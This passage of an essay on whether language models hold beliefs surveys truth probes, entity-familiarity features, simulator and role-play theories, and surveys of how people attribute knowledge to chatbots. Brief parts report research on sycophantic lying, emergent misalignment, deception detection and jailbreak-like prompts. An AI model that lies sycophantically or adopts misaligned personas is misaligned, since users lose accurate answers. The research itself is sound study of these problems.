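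However, users set these agents' goals, and each session typically starts without any memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to say that a stable belief is guiding it. They suggest that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it.

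That suggestion doesn't help with a base model, which has no user to please. Goldstein and Levinstein treat representation mainly as a question about the network and action mainly as a question about the chatbot built on it. Their positive case therefore applies fairly well to base models, but most of their evidence about action doesn't. Researchers can still test directly whether the representations guide the text that a base model produces.

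### How to build a truth probe

Othello-GPT's probe read the state of a board. A truth probe is meant to read whether a network treats a sentence as true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe a standard way to build one:

1. Collect sentences with known answers, half of them true. One set has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France."
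2. Run the model on each sentence and record the activity at one layer, at the final full stop. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Subtract the average activity, then use 70% of the sentences to fit a direction *w* that separates the true ones from the false ones.
4. Test the probe on the remaining 30%, and then on other kinds of sentence.

If *h* is the activity after the average has been subtracted, the probe's probability that the sentence is true is

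p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers and the fitted direction were (1, 0). A sentence with activity (2, 1) would score 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, and one with activity (−2, 1) would score −2, which gives 0.12. The second number doesn't affect the score, so it could carry information about something else, such as the topic.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false sentence above every true one.

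Early probes detected something that correlated with truth in the sentences they were first tested on but wasn't truth itself. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers that separated true from false statements with high accuracy. Their statements were all affirmative, like "Penguins can fly", with no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. Collin Burns and colleagues had developed a method that looked for consistent answers and needed no labels, but it also proved fragile.

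Later work explains much of the failure. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer on plain sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones. From the fourth layer to the tenth, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes classified nearly every true negated sentence as false and nearly every false one as true. This is perhaps because the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together. "Paris" and "Australia" don't, so the probe labels "The city of Paris is not in Australia" false, although it is true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. The network apparently takes the "not" into account only after several layers.

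### Four conditions for a belief

After finding these failures, the same two philosophers asked what a successful probe would have to show. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer. | Probe well-settled facts from the training text. |
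| Coherence | The state respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. | Probe negations, combinations and paraphrases. |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for every subject. | Train a probe on one subject and test it on others. |
| Use | The state helps to determine what the model writes. | Change the state and see whether the output changes accordingly. |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have false beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to explain why models perform so well and because researchers need somewhere to start. Similarly, someone learning an unknown language starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. Researchers can later use the method to look for false beliefs, as in the work on belief depth, where probes mostly classed implanted falsehoods as true.

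**Accuracy.** Current probes easily meet this condition for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on cities from the early or middle layers onwards. Probes are worse at predicting whether a model's own answer will be right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity improved these predictions by at most about three percentage points over simple features of the prompt, such as the kind of question. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also reports small gains over information available from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding internal activity raised the AUROC by about 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model.

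A probe that seems to detect errors may only be detecting hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates the two by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. After accounting for difficulty, internal activity early in the model's reasoning added little to predictions of which answers were right across different questions, but it still helped tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The same-question result is much better evidence that the activity reflects something about the answer itself.

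**Coherence.** Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer shouldn't be confident both that it does and that it doesn't. Results on negation are now good in the middle layers, and probes trained on single facts also work on pairs joined by "and". However, many states other than beliefs could pass these tests. For example, a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass, because those beliefs are largely consistent too.

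The evidence on uniformity is mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But they almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lying (AUROC about 0.55), in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims, for instance, to have a PhD in mathematics. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on every one, so a general direction existed even though training on one kind hadn't found it.

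Poulis and colleagues found other limits. A sentence such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, requires the network to count. A probe trained directly on such sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. The facts about the cities were equally familiar in both cases. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence also made the fitted direction almost perpendicular to the original.

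The most direct way to test whether a model uses a representation is to change it and see whether the model's output changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper, the representation helped produce the original recommendation. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a simpler test in 2023. They altered activity along a truth direction while a model was judging whether a statement was true or false, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

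Ying and colleagues tried to improve a Llama model's answers to about a thousand factual questions by adding truth directions to its activity. Directions specific to one subject or kind of truth raised the log probability of the right answer, relative to a wrong one, by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered this relative log probability by 0.07. The helpful directions had almost no effect when the model had initially favoured the wrong answer, so they strengthened right answers it already favoured rather than supplying missing facts.

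These results show uniformity and use separately, but they don't show a single internal marker of truth that the model uses whatever the subject. The direction that tracks truth across subjects isn't one that the model clearly relies on, and the directions it does rely on are narrower. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of narrower ones that a probe can read but the network doesn't use as a unit. Their test contained only factual questions, which favoured directions concerned with facts.

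Most of these experiments used post-trained models. Poulis and colleagues chose them because they follow instructions better. Ying and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions, and found that probes trained on other kinds of truth were better at detecting sycophantic lying in the base versions. For two Llama models, the AUROC was 0.74 before post-training and around 0.6 after it. Base models represent truth more uniformly in this respect, so we can't assume they are merely rougher versions of the assistant.

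### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model might also have an internal signal for whether it has any information about something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such a signal. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activity with a small number of features chosen from thousands or millions. Unlike a probe, it isn't trained to detect a particular property.

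Researchers asked the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and not the other. One feature responded to known names such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to unknown names such as the invented player Wilson Brown, the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*, and "Turquoise Submarine". Both features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. The researchers found similar features in a Llama model.

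These features exist in base models, but the best-known effects of changing them come from the post-trained version of Gemma, which has learned to decline some questions. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. In one example, it declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced how often it declined. Post-training seems to have given these existing features a new use.

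The researchers also found part of the mechanism. To answer a question about a player, later parts of the network have to retrieve information from the position of the player's name. They attend more to that position when the name is known, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduces this attention.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a related arrangement in Claude. A circuit for answering "I don't know" is active by default, and a feature for known names switches it off. The researchers suggest that Claude often makes things up when that feature switches the circuit off by mistake. This could easily happen with someone whose name is familiar but whose birthday never appeared in the training text.

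Ferrando and colleagues write that their results suggest models "might have self-knowledge". The abstract published by the ICLR conference makes a stronger claim, that *Do I Know This Entity?* "shows that models can have self-knowledge". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because recognising a name isn't the same as knowing what one knows about it, just as most people recognise many actors whose films they couldn't name.

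The order of the words also limits what the feature can represent. Ferrando and colleagues read the feature at the last token of the name, and a language model processes text from left to right. If the name comes before the question, the feature can't depend on whether the question is about a birthplace or a height. It can at most indicate that the model has *some* information about the person. One of the names that activated the "unknown" feature was "Michael Joordan", a misspelling, though most readers could still say what sport he played. Here too, the feature seems to respond more to an unfamiliar string of letters than to missing facts.

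Researchers could separate familiarity from knowledge by training a base model on two groups of invented people. Names in the first group would appear in thousands of attendance lists with no other information, while names in the second would appear rarely but in varied, informative biographies. If the "known" feature responded more to the first group, it would signal familiarity. If it responded more to the second, and also predicted which questions the model could answer, it would come much closer to knowledge of what the model knows.

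When asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, the smaller Gemma model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features shifted its answers only slightly. The features that influenced whether the model declined a question were therefore only weakly connected to what it wrote about its own knowledge. On the integration reading, this is a case of poorly integrated information.

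### From features to whole thoughts

Finding a feature for a name doesn't establish that a model has a belief about that person. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to identify whole propositional attitudes, not only the concepts that are active. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, because expecting a war is very different from wanting one. Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that would list a system's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence as it runs. To avoid disputes about minds, he allows the log to use broader notions of goal and representation that apply even to a thermostat.

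No current method comes close. Probes usually test one proposition at a time, and researchers have to know the right answers in order to train them. Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody thought to look for, but these are mostly concepts rather than propositions. One well-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes to other bridges. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress with probes that detect names and countries separately and then match them, which lets them extract "Greg lives in Italy" from a short text.

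Another method, causal tracing, finds the activity that matters most for producing a particular fact. Researchers have used it to edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower, which suggests that the edit changed more than one sentence. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. On the integration reading, the new information was available from the tower to Rome but not from Rome to the tower. Saying simply that the edit changed the model's belief would be misleading.

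According to Chalmers, most theories hold that what a state represents depends on its information (what in the world it correlates with) or its use (how it affects later processing and behaviour). These criteria can give different answers. Suppose a base model's activity carries information about the Tarn Bridge's weight limit in both quizzes and route plans, but this information affects the output only in quizzes. The model then represents the limit in both cases by the first criterion, but only in quizzes by the second. Neither answer describes the network better, and the two measurements are more informative than a ruling on whether the model "really" represents the limit.

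### One state, several attributions

Even a state that carries information and has effects may fit several descriptions of what it represents. A direction that separates true sentences from false ones may represent that a claim is true, that most people accept it, or that it is easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this ambiguity is hard to avoid, because researchers need settled facts to train and test a probe, and such facts are usually also widely accepted and easy to verify online.

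The results on fiction make the problem more pressing. Ying and colleagues' data counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although Frodo never existed, and probes trained on fiction worked well on facts. Both kinds of sentence might simply be ones that would appear in a well-informed text, and tracking that would help a base model predict text. Shanahan used a similar example about Frodo to argue that a model treats facts and fiction alike. However, a model could also represent truth in the real world and truth in a story in overlapping ways, as people presumably do. Ying and colleagues did find narrower directions alongside the general one.

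Researchers can rule out some descriptions of what a probe detects by testing it on statements for which those descriptions predict different results. For example, common misconceptions are widely accepted but false, and obscure facts are true but hard to look up. If a probe trained on settled facts classified both correctly, popularity and ease of checking would no longer explain its success. It might still be tracking what experts write, and testing it on sentences drawn from expert sources could not rule that out. A similar difficulty arises with people. We can't tell from Alice's behavior whether she believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda or only that every reliable atlas puts it there, because the two beliefs would lead her to act in almost exactly the same way.

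Chalmers leaves open whether a pure language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks such a model can represent at least the structure of the world. Frankish suspected that for chatbots, describing the attitudes in either way picks out the same patterns. But the difference matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether a model knows anything about Rwanda.

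### Why an interpretationist can ignore all this

Goldstein and Levinstein note that, for an interpretationist, a system's particular inner states aren't directly relevant to whether it has beliefs. People successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without examining anyone's brain. If a model used a fact correctly in every quiz, letter and route plan, an interpretationist would say it had the belief even if every probe failed. A failed probe is weak evidence in any case because, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge, the network might represent truth in a way that no single direction can capture.

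Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations, but they look for them in language models for a practical reason. Economists can infer what people believe from the bets they accept, but a language model can't receive money and may not care about it. Its behaviour is also limited to text. They therefore think inner states are a better guide to a model's beliefs than to a person's, and that it wouldn't be very useful to say models have beliefs if they lacked suitable inner states.

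An interpretationist can accept the practical point and still deny that belief consists in those inner states. Internal evidence may help predict what a model will do in untested situations, much as a brain scan might help a doctor predict a patient's behaviour. Such evidence matters more to supplemented interpretationists who want to exclude systems like Block's machine. The altered Othello board provides the evidence they need, because the network went on to predict moves for a position that the moves in its prompt had not produced.

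## Role-play and assertion tests: which thing would hold the belief

A good base model can continue a flat-earther's essay and an astronomer's lecture equally well. Anyone who says it knows the Earth is round therefore has to say what "it" refers to. It could be the weights, which are the same for both texts. It could also be one conversation, or one character, such as the astronomer. A test may find something like a belief in one of these but not in the others.

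### Simulators and their characters

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compared language models to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person and a rock, but the laws have no goals of their own, even though the person does. Similarly, janus argued, a base model is a rule for continuing texts (a simulator), and the people in those texts are what it simulates (simulacra). A simulacrum can have goals and opinions even if the simulator has none.

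A simplified calculation shows how one set of weights can produce opposite opinions. Suppose that only an astronomer or a flat-earther could be writing. Then

p(next word | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next word | author, text)

where the sum runs over the two authors. Say the astronomer would write "round" next with a probability of 0.99 and the flat-earther with a probability of 0.05. If the text so far makes the astronomer 90% likely, the probability of "round" is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.90. If the text opens with a complaint about NASA's lies and makes the flat-earther 90% likely, the probability drops to about 0.14. These numbers are invented, and a real network needn't contain a list of authors. But the only thing that changed between the two cases was the estimate of who is writing.

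This also explains some apparent ignorance. In *Janus' Simulators*, Alexander retells a story about a user who got a poor answer from an early model, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. The model had the information, but the first prompt didn't elicit it.

Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should think of chatbots as playing roles, so that they can say the character believes something without ascribing human traits to the network. One of their examples is twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot playing that part may never settle on an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier replies. In that case, the character had no single object in mind during the game, although its replies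 all read as if it did.

The word "role-play" can mislead because human actors have opinions of their own, apart from the parts they play, and janus's simulator needn't have any. Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that researchers use the vocabulary of role-play in different and possibly contradictory ways, so it's worth asking whether a claim about role-play assumes an actor with its own opinions.

Chatbots usually seem to have one character, which developers had to create. In the 2025 essay *the void*, nostalgebraist argues that the developers left this character badly underspecified. Early developers had base models write the lines of a helpful AI assistant when no such assistant existed, so the training text contained no real examples for the models to draw on.

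Marks and colleagues call their version of the idea the persona selection model. On this account, a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They illustrate it with a story that a base model continued. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and doesn't know that he wants it himself. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, the network needs the information that David wants the job, but must keep it out of Linda's thoughts and remarks.

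Marks and colleagues also consider a character who states that water boils at 50 °C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, may not know any better, or may have a hidden purpose, such as sending a coded message. A tester can tell the first two apart by changing the character. If the model also writes a careful lesson in which a chemistry teacher gives 50 °C, the network probably lacks the right figure.

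A character can easily know less than the network has information about, as Linda does, but it can't reliably know more unless it reads the extra information in the prompt or works it out. Marks and colleagues make the same assumption when they say that assistants miscount the letters in "strawberry" because the underlying model "itself does not know the number of R's". They apply the ordinary word "know" to the network here, not to the character, even though they are wary of attributing beliefs to networks.

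They leave open whether the characters account for everything an assistant does. On one extreme view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. On the opposite view, the network has no aims and is like an operating system that the Assistant runs on. Only the first view gives the network a perspective that could differ from the Assistant's.

### What people talk to

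Chalmers starts from conversations instead. In Congdon's summary of the options, a person chatting with a language model might be talking to the abstract model, a piece of hardware that runs it, a virtual instance, or a thread. The model seems too broad, because the same weights may serve thousands of people at once. Hardware also fits badly, because one machine handles many conversations and one conversation can move between machines. Chalmers concludes that people talk to virtual entities tied to a conversation and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which stays the same cart even if a different server handles each click.

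Congdon objects that this deals mostly with the mechanics and avoids the more interesting question of what, if anything, it is like to be the other party. But the mechanics are useful for studying knowledge, because we can use them to work out which statements have to be consistent with each other. If the believer lasts for only one conversation, then only the statements within that conversation do.

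The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, and only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character exists in the conversation rather than in the machines. They argue that it is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, so it can survive a change of machine much as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when a new man takes over the role. They first made the case in January 2026. Their June revision is more cautious, offering only a plausibility argument that assumes interpretationism.

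The revision begins with a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next outburst from her love of courtly order, or equally well from Roberta's beliefs about the Queen and Roberta's own wish to keep the game going. The second explanation needs two minds, the players', instead of four, and it still works when someone steps out of character to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that the Queen has no mind of her own.

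They then consider three explanations of why it helps to attribute beliefs to a chatbot's character:

- The network has a mind and plays the character, as Roberta plays the Queen. They reject this partly because several models may contribute to one conversation, and partly because, outside dialogues, a network can produce text that makes no psychological sense.
- The user is pretending alone, like Chuck in the film *Cast Away*, who befriends a volleyball called Wilson. They reject this because Wilson does nothing. If Chuck's brother joined him, the two would have no reason to agree on what Wilson thought, whereas two users can both predict what a chatbot will say and find out who was right.
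- The character has a mind, which they consider the most plausible explanation.

Something doesn't need a mind for us to make predictions about it and check them. Readers of a serialised novel can predict what the heroine will do and check in the next instalment. Keeling and Street would presumably say that the novelist's mind explains the heroine, so their case depends heavily on the network not having a mind. They also leave out the possibility that a character's text is predictable because it follows the patterns of people who had beliefs, even though neither the network nor the character has any. Similarly, someone watching a recorded interview can predict the next answer from the speaker's beliefs, though the recording has none. Unlike a recording, a chatbot can answer new questions, and an interpretationist will think this difference is decisive.

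The argument doesn't extend easily to base models. Keeling and Street set aside ordinary fictional characters and discuss characters that arise while a user and a network try to predict each other. When a base model writes an essay by a flat-earther, no user is talking to the flat-earther, so this mutual prediction doesn't occur.

### Playing Darwin

If a character contradicts what its network has learned, researchers can check whether the network's internal activity follows the character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) did this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using two post-trained models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, and fifteen personas: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of particular periods. For each persona, they had a language model generate 120 false claims that the person would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether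 transmits light waves", and 120 on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Because all the claims are false, truth can't explain a difference in internal activity between the two sets.

They produced the characters in four ways. The two simplest were a prompt describing the person and a set of up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life. The third was to train models on 300 answers written in character. The fourth and most thorough, which they call Open Character Training, starts with a short description of the person's voice and worldview. They train the model to prefer responses that fit this description, then train it on the character's descriptions of itself.

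Given only a prompt, Llama answered every question about its identity in character. To see what had changed inside the model, Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had the model assert a claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and then asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

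These are the results for Llama. The last row is a comparison with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly much more widely.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
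| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the misaligned models were tested on different falsehoods. Their probe score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible for them.

Internal activity moved only partly towards the character's view. With every method, claims the person would have accepted ended with higher scores, relative to where they started, than claims the person would have rejected. After training on answers in character, false claims the person would have accepted scored 0.43 on the probe, compared with 0.86 for true claims the person would have accepted. The 0.43 was a rise of only 0.05, which implies a score of about 0.38 before training, perhaps because a respectable old theory produces activity more like that of a truth than an ordinary falsehood does.

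The challenges gave similar results. The model trained on 300 answers defended true claims 65% of the time and the character's mistaken claims 14% of the time, and it almost never defended falsehoods the character would have rejected. It often withdrew a claim while continuing to speak as the character. This is hard to explain if the character had simply replaced what the network had learned. In Darwin's case, the network would be supplying his voice and some of his opinions, while information he never had still influenced which claims he would defend.

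Open Character Training went further. Llama became 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts that the character couldn't have known. On a truth probe retrained for the new model, scores for truths that the character's era had rejected also fell relative to scores for truths it had accepted. In a model trained this thoroughly, the distinction between what the character holds and what the network has stored starts to become less clear.

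Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for the probe scores and the behaviour together, and acknowledge that a probe may track how likely or coherent a claim is rather than whether the model takes it to be true. They suggest that role-play selects a character the network already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes the network's worldview. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a change of character too, in which the training gives the model evidence that the Assistant is the kind of person who gives dangerous advice. If they are right, a truth probe may partly measure the outlook of the model's default character, and its scores should not be treated as a direct measure of what the weights contain.

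### Lying, pretending or changing one's mind

Contradictions between contexts are hard to interpret even when nobody has trained the model to play a role. To catch a model lying, researchers often find out what it believes in one context, then look for statements that contradict that belief in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* objects that the model may no longer hold the belief in the second context.

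In one experiment, researchers told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When asked about itself, Gemini said it was Qwen, and the researchers found it very difficult to change its answer without strong contrary evidence or a prompt close to a jailbreak. But when they gave Gemini an implausible dramatic role, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, telling it "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made it return to its real identity. They conclude that the Qwen prompt seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

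They reject the alternative that Gemini was only obeying its instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. But that instruction also implies that the model isn't Qwen, so an obedient model should treat it differently. Identity is also an unusual subject, since a model has little evidence about its own name beyond its training and its prompt. A prompt that placed Paris in Germany would contradict much more evidence.

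Suppose a model says p in one context and not-p in another. In the second, it may be lying or playing a part, or the context may have changed its belief, and its words can be the same in all three cases. With a person, we could keep the belief fixed and vary the reward for lying, but a language model would receive the reward as a text description, which may itself change the belief or suggest a part to play. The problem is worse for a base model, because it has no default character whose statements could serve as the honest baseline.

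### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

Sincere assertion normally connects what a speaker says to what the speaker believes. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though it could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. It isn't absurd to say that it is raining but *Robin* doesn't believe it.

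In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise this. They took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and asked twelve models whether a speaker called Robin made sense when she added "but I don't believe that". For comparison, Robin also added the harmless "but that's okay" and the contradictory "but it isn't". Like people, nearly all the models judged that Moore's kind of sentence made less sense than the harmless one and more sense than the contradiction.

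The models responded to what Robin was doing, not just to a familiar string of words. Rewording the sentence hardly made them more likely to accept it, but changing her situation did. In one version, a teacher has her read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment of her own, so she no longer vouches for the first half. When the models reasoned before answering, this change raised the share that accepted the sentence by 53 percentage points on average. Acceptance rose 6 points for the harmless sentence and fell 4 points for "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin doesn't read from the worksheet.

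Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about what a speaker in Robin's position would say. Suppose Robin has seen the inspection reports for a glass walkway but still believes that it isn't safe. Most of the models expected her to say that it isn't safe, rather than "It is safe, but I don't believe it." Yet when the researchers gave them the second sentence and asked what situation Robin might be in, they often picked the one in which she has seen the reports but still believes the walkway isn't safe. With reasoning switched on, models in the different families accepted 27% to 58% of the situations in which they had said she wouldn't use that sentence. Reasoning made this mismatch more common. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which points to a likely source of the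 judgements. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

On the integration reading, the models have information about assertion but don't use it consistently when they interpret a speaker. The experiment doesn't show whether a model's own statements express beliefs, because the models were judging Robin. A system without beliefs could pass, and someone who gave inconsistent answers about Robin could still believe their own statements.

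Moore's paradox arises only when the one who makes the assertion is also the one who lacks the belief. "The Earth is round, but the writer of this essay doesn't believe it" makes sense. It also describes a base model in the middle of a flat-earth essay quite well, because the information that the Earth is round is in the weights, and the writer who denies it is a character.

### What the base model has

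The concept of belief applies poorly to a base model that can play both an astronomer and a flat-earther. The model denies that the Earth is round too readily to meet Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. If we instead attribute the belief to the character or the conversation, the astronomer meets the conditions and the flat-earther doesn't, but neither of them is the base model.

"The base model knows that the Earth is round" makes better sense on the integration reading, because the information can matter even in texts that deny it. On a common flat map, Santiago and Sydney are on opposite sides of the world, so a flat-earther has to explain how an airliner can fly between them nonstop. If a base model writing as a flat-earther has him bring up this flight unprompted and explain it away, it may be using information about a round Earth to make his denial convincing. It may also be copying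 an argument that flat-earthers often have, so a tester would need to choose a route that flat-earth texts never mention.

The obvious reply is that people also answer differently in different settings. A barrister argues for a client she thinks is guilty, and parents tell their children about Father Christmas. Keeling and Street cite the sociologist Erving Goffman, who treated the self as a character performed for an audience, and William James, who thought a man had as many social selves as there were groups whose opinion he cared about. Sincere beliefs can vary too. The philosopher David Lewis once thought that a street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different parts of this inconsistent picture at different times.

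The reply is right that a contradiction between settings doesn't rule out belief. Anyone who used that standard would have to deny that Lewis had beliefs about the street. But Lewis had a reason to correct his picture of the town once he noticed the problem, because he had to find his way around the same town whichever part of the picture he was using. The barrister can go home and tell her husband what she really thinks. An assistant is a little like her, since a user can often get its usual character back by telling it to stop playing a part. A base model has no usual character to return to, so if a user tells it "You can stop roleplaying now", the answer comes from another character.

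## Surveys and text studies of how people use the words

Philosophers' accounts of belief fit base models badly, but the meanings of "believe" and "know" depend at least partly on how people use the words. If nearly everyone says that language models know things, this is some evidence that "know" covers what models do. Researchers have collected such evidence by surveying people and by counting words in print. Nearly all of it is about chatbots, not base models.

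### Asking the experts

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-4 knows that the Earth is round. They took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and restated each for language models. The simplest, from Crispin Sartwell, requires only a true belief that fits with the model's other beliefs. A model that believed the Earth is round but also believed ships could fall off its edge would not meet this definition. The second definition adds justification. The third, based on Williamson, treats knowledge as a state of its own kind. The fourth requires the belief to come from intellectual virtues, such as carefulness. The fifth, based on J. L. Austin, ties knowledge to making correct predictions in practice.

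Sartwell's definition is closest to the integration reading, but it also requires truth. Fierro and colleagues compared the definitions with research on language models and found gaps and inconsistencies in how researchers think about knowledge.

They also asked about a hundred professional philosophers and computer scientists which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models can be said to know things. Asking both questions can help show whether people who disagree about whether GPT-4 knows that the Earth is round disagree about GPT-4 or only mean different things by "know".

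However, what people say about a word can differ from how they use it. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025), a study of 17 populations in 11 countries, tested whether people expect more evidence before they say that someone knows something if a mistake would have serious consequences. The stakes made no detectable difference when the story fixed how much evidence a character had, but they did when the question was how much evidence the character should collect. The researchers conclude that people's beliefs about when to ascribe knowledge differ significantly from their practice. A computer scientist could likewise deny in a survey that models know anything, but still complain at work that a model doesn't know about the latest version of Python.

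### What the public attributes to chatbots

In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100. Two thirds chose a number above 1, and people who used such tools more often gave higher ratings. Live Science reported the result under the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, which is too strong because even a rating of 2 counts towards the two thirds. In a second survey a year later, 57% chose a number above 1, but the median rating was only 6.

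The second survey is more relevant to knowledge. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults how far ChatGPT was capable of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, including knowing, memory and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness. On average, people rated ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for the intelligence states and 12 for the experience states. Most people therefore seem able to say that a chatbot knows things without implying that it feels anything. People who rated ChatGPT highly for knowing also tended to rate it highly for memory and deciding.

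The researchers published no separate average for knowing, and "capable of knowing" is vague. A respondent who rated ChatGPT 80 may have meant that it has beliefs that meet some standard for knowledge, or only that it contains a lot of facts.

The same people also guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they were told was ChatGPT's choice, and could change their answer. When the advice disagreed with them, they switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence more highly switched more often, while those who attributed more experience to it switched slightly less often. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was no more accurate than people's own guesses, so switching didn't help them. These are correlations, so they can't establish that the high ratings caused the trust. But people use the word "know" largely to identify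 sources of information, and the results suggest that they treat a chatbot as one when they credit it with knowing.

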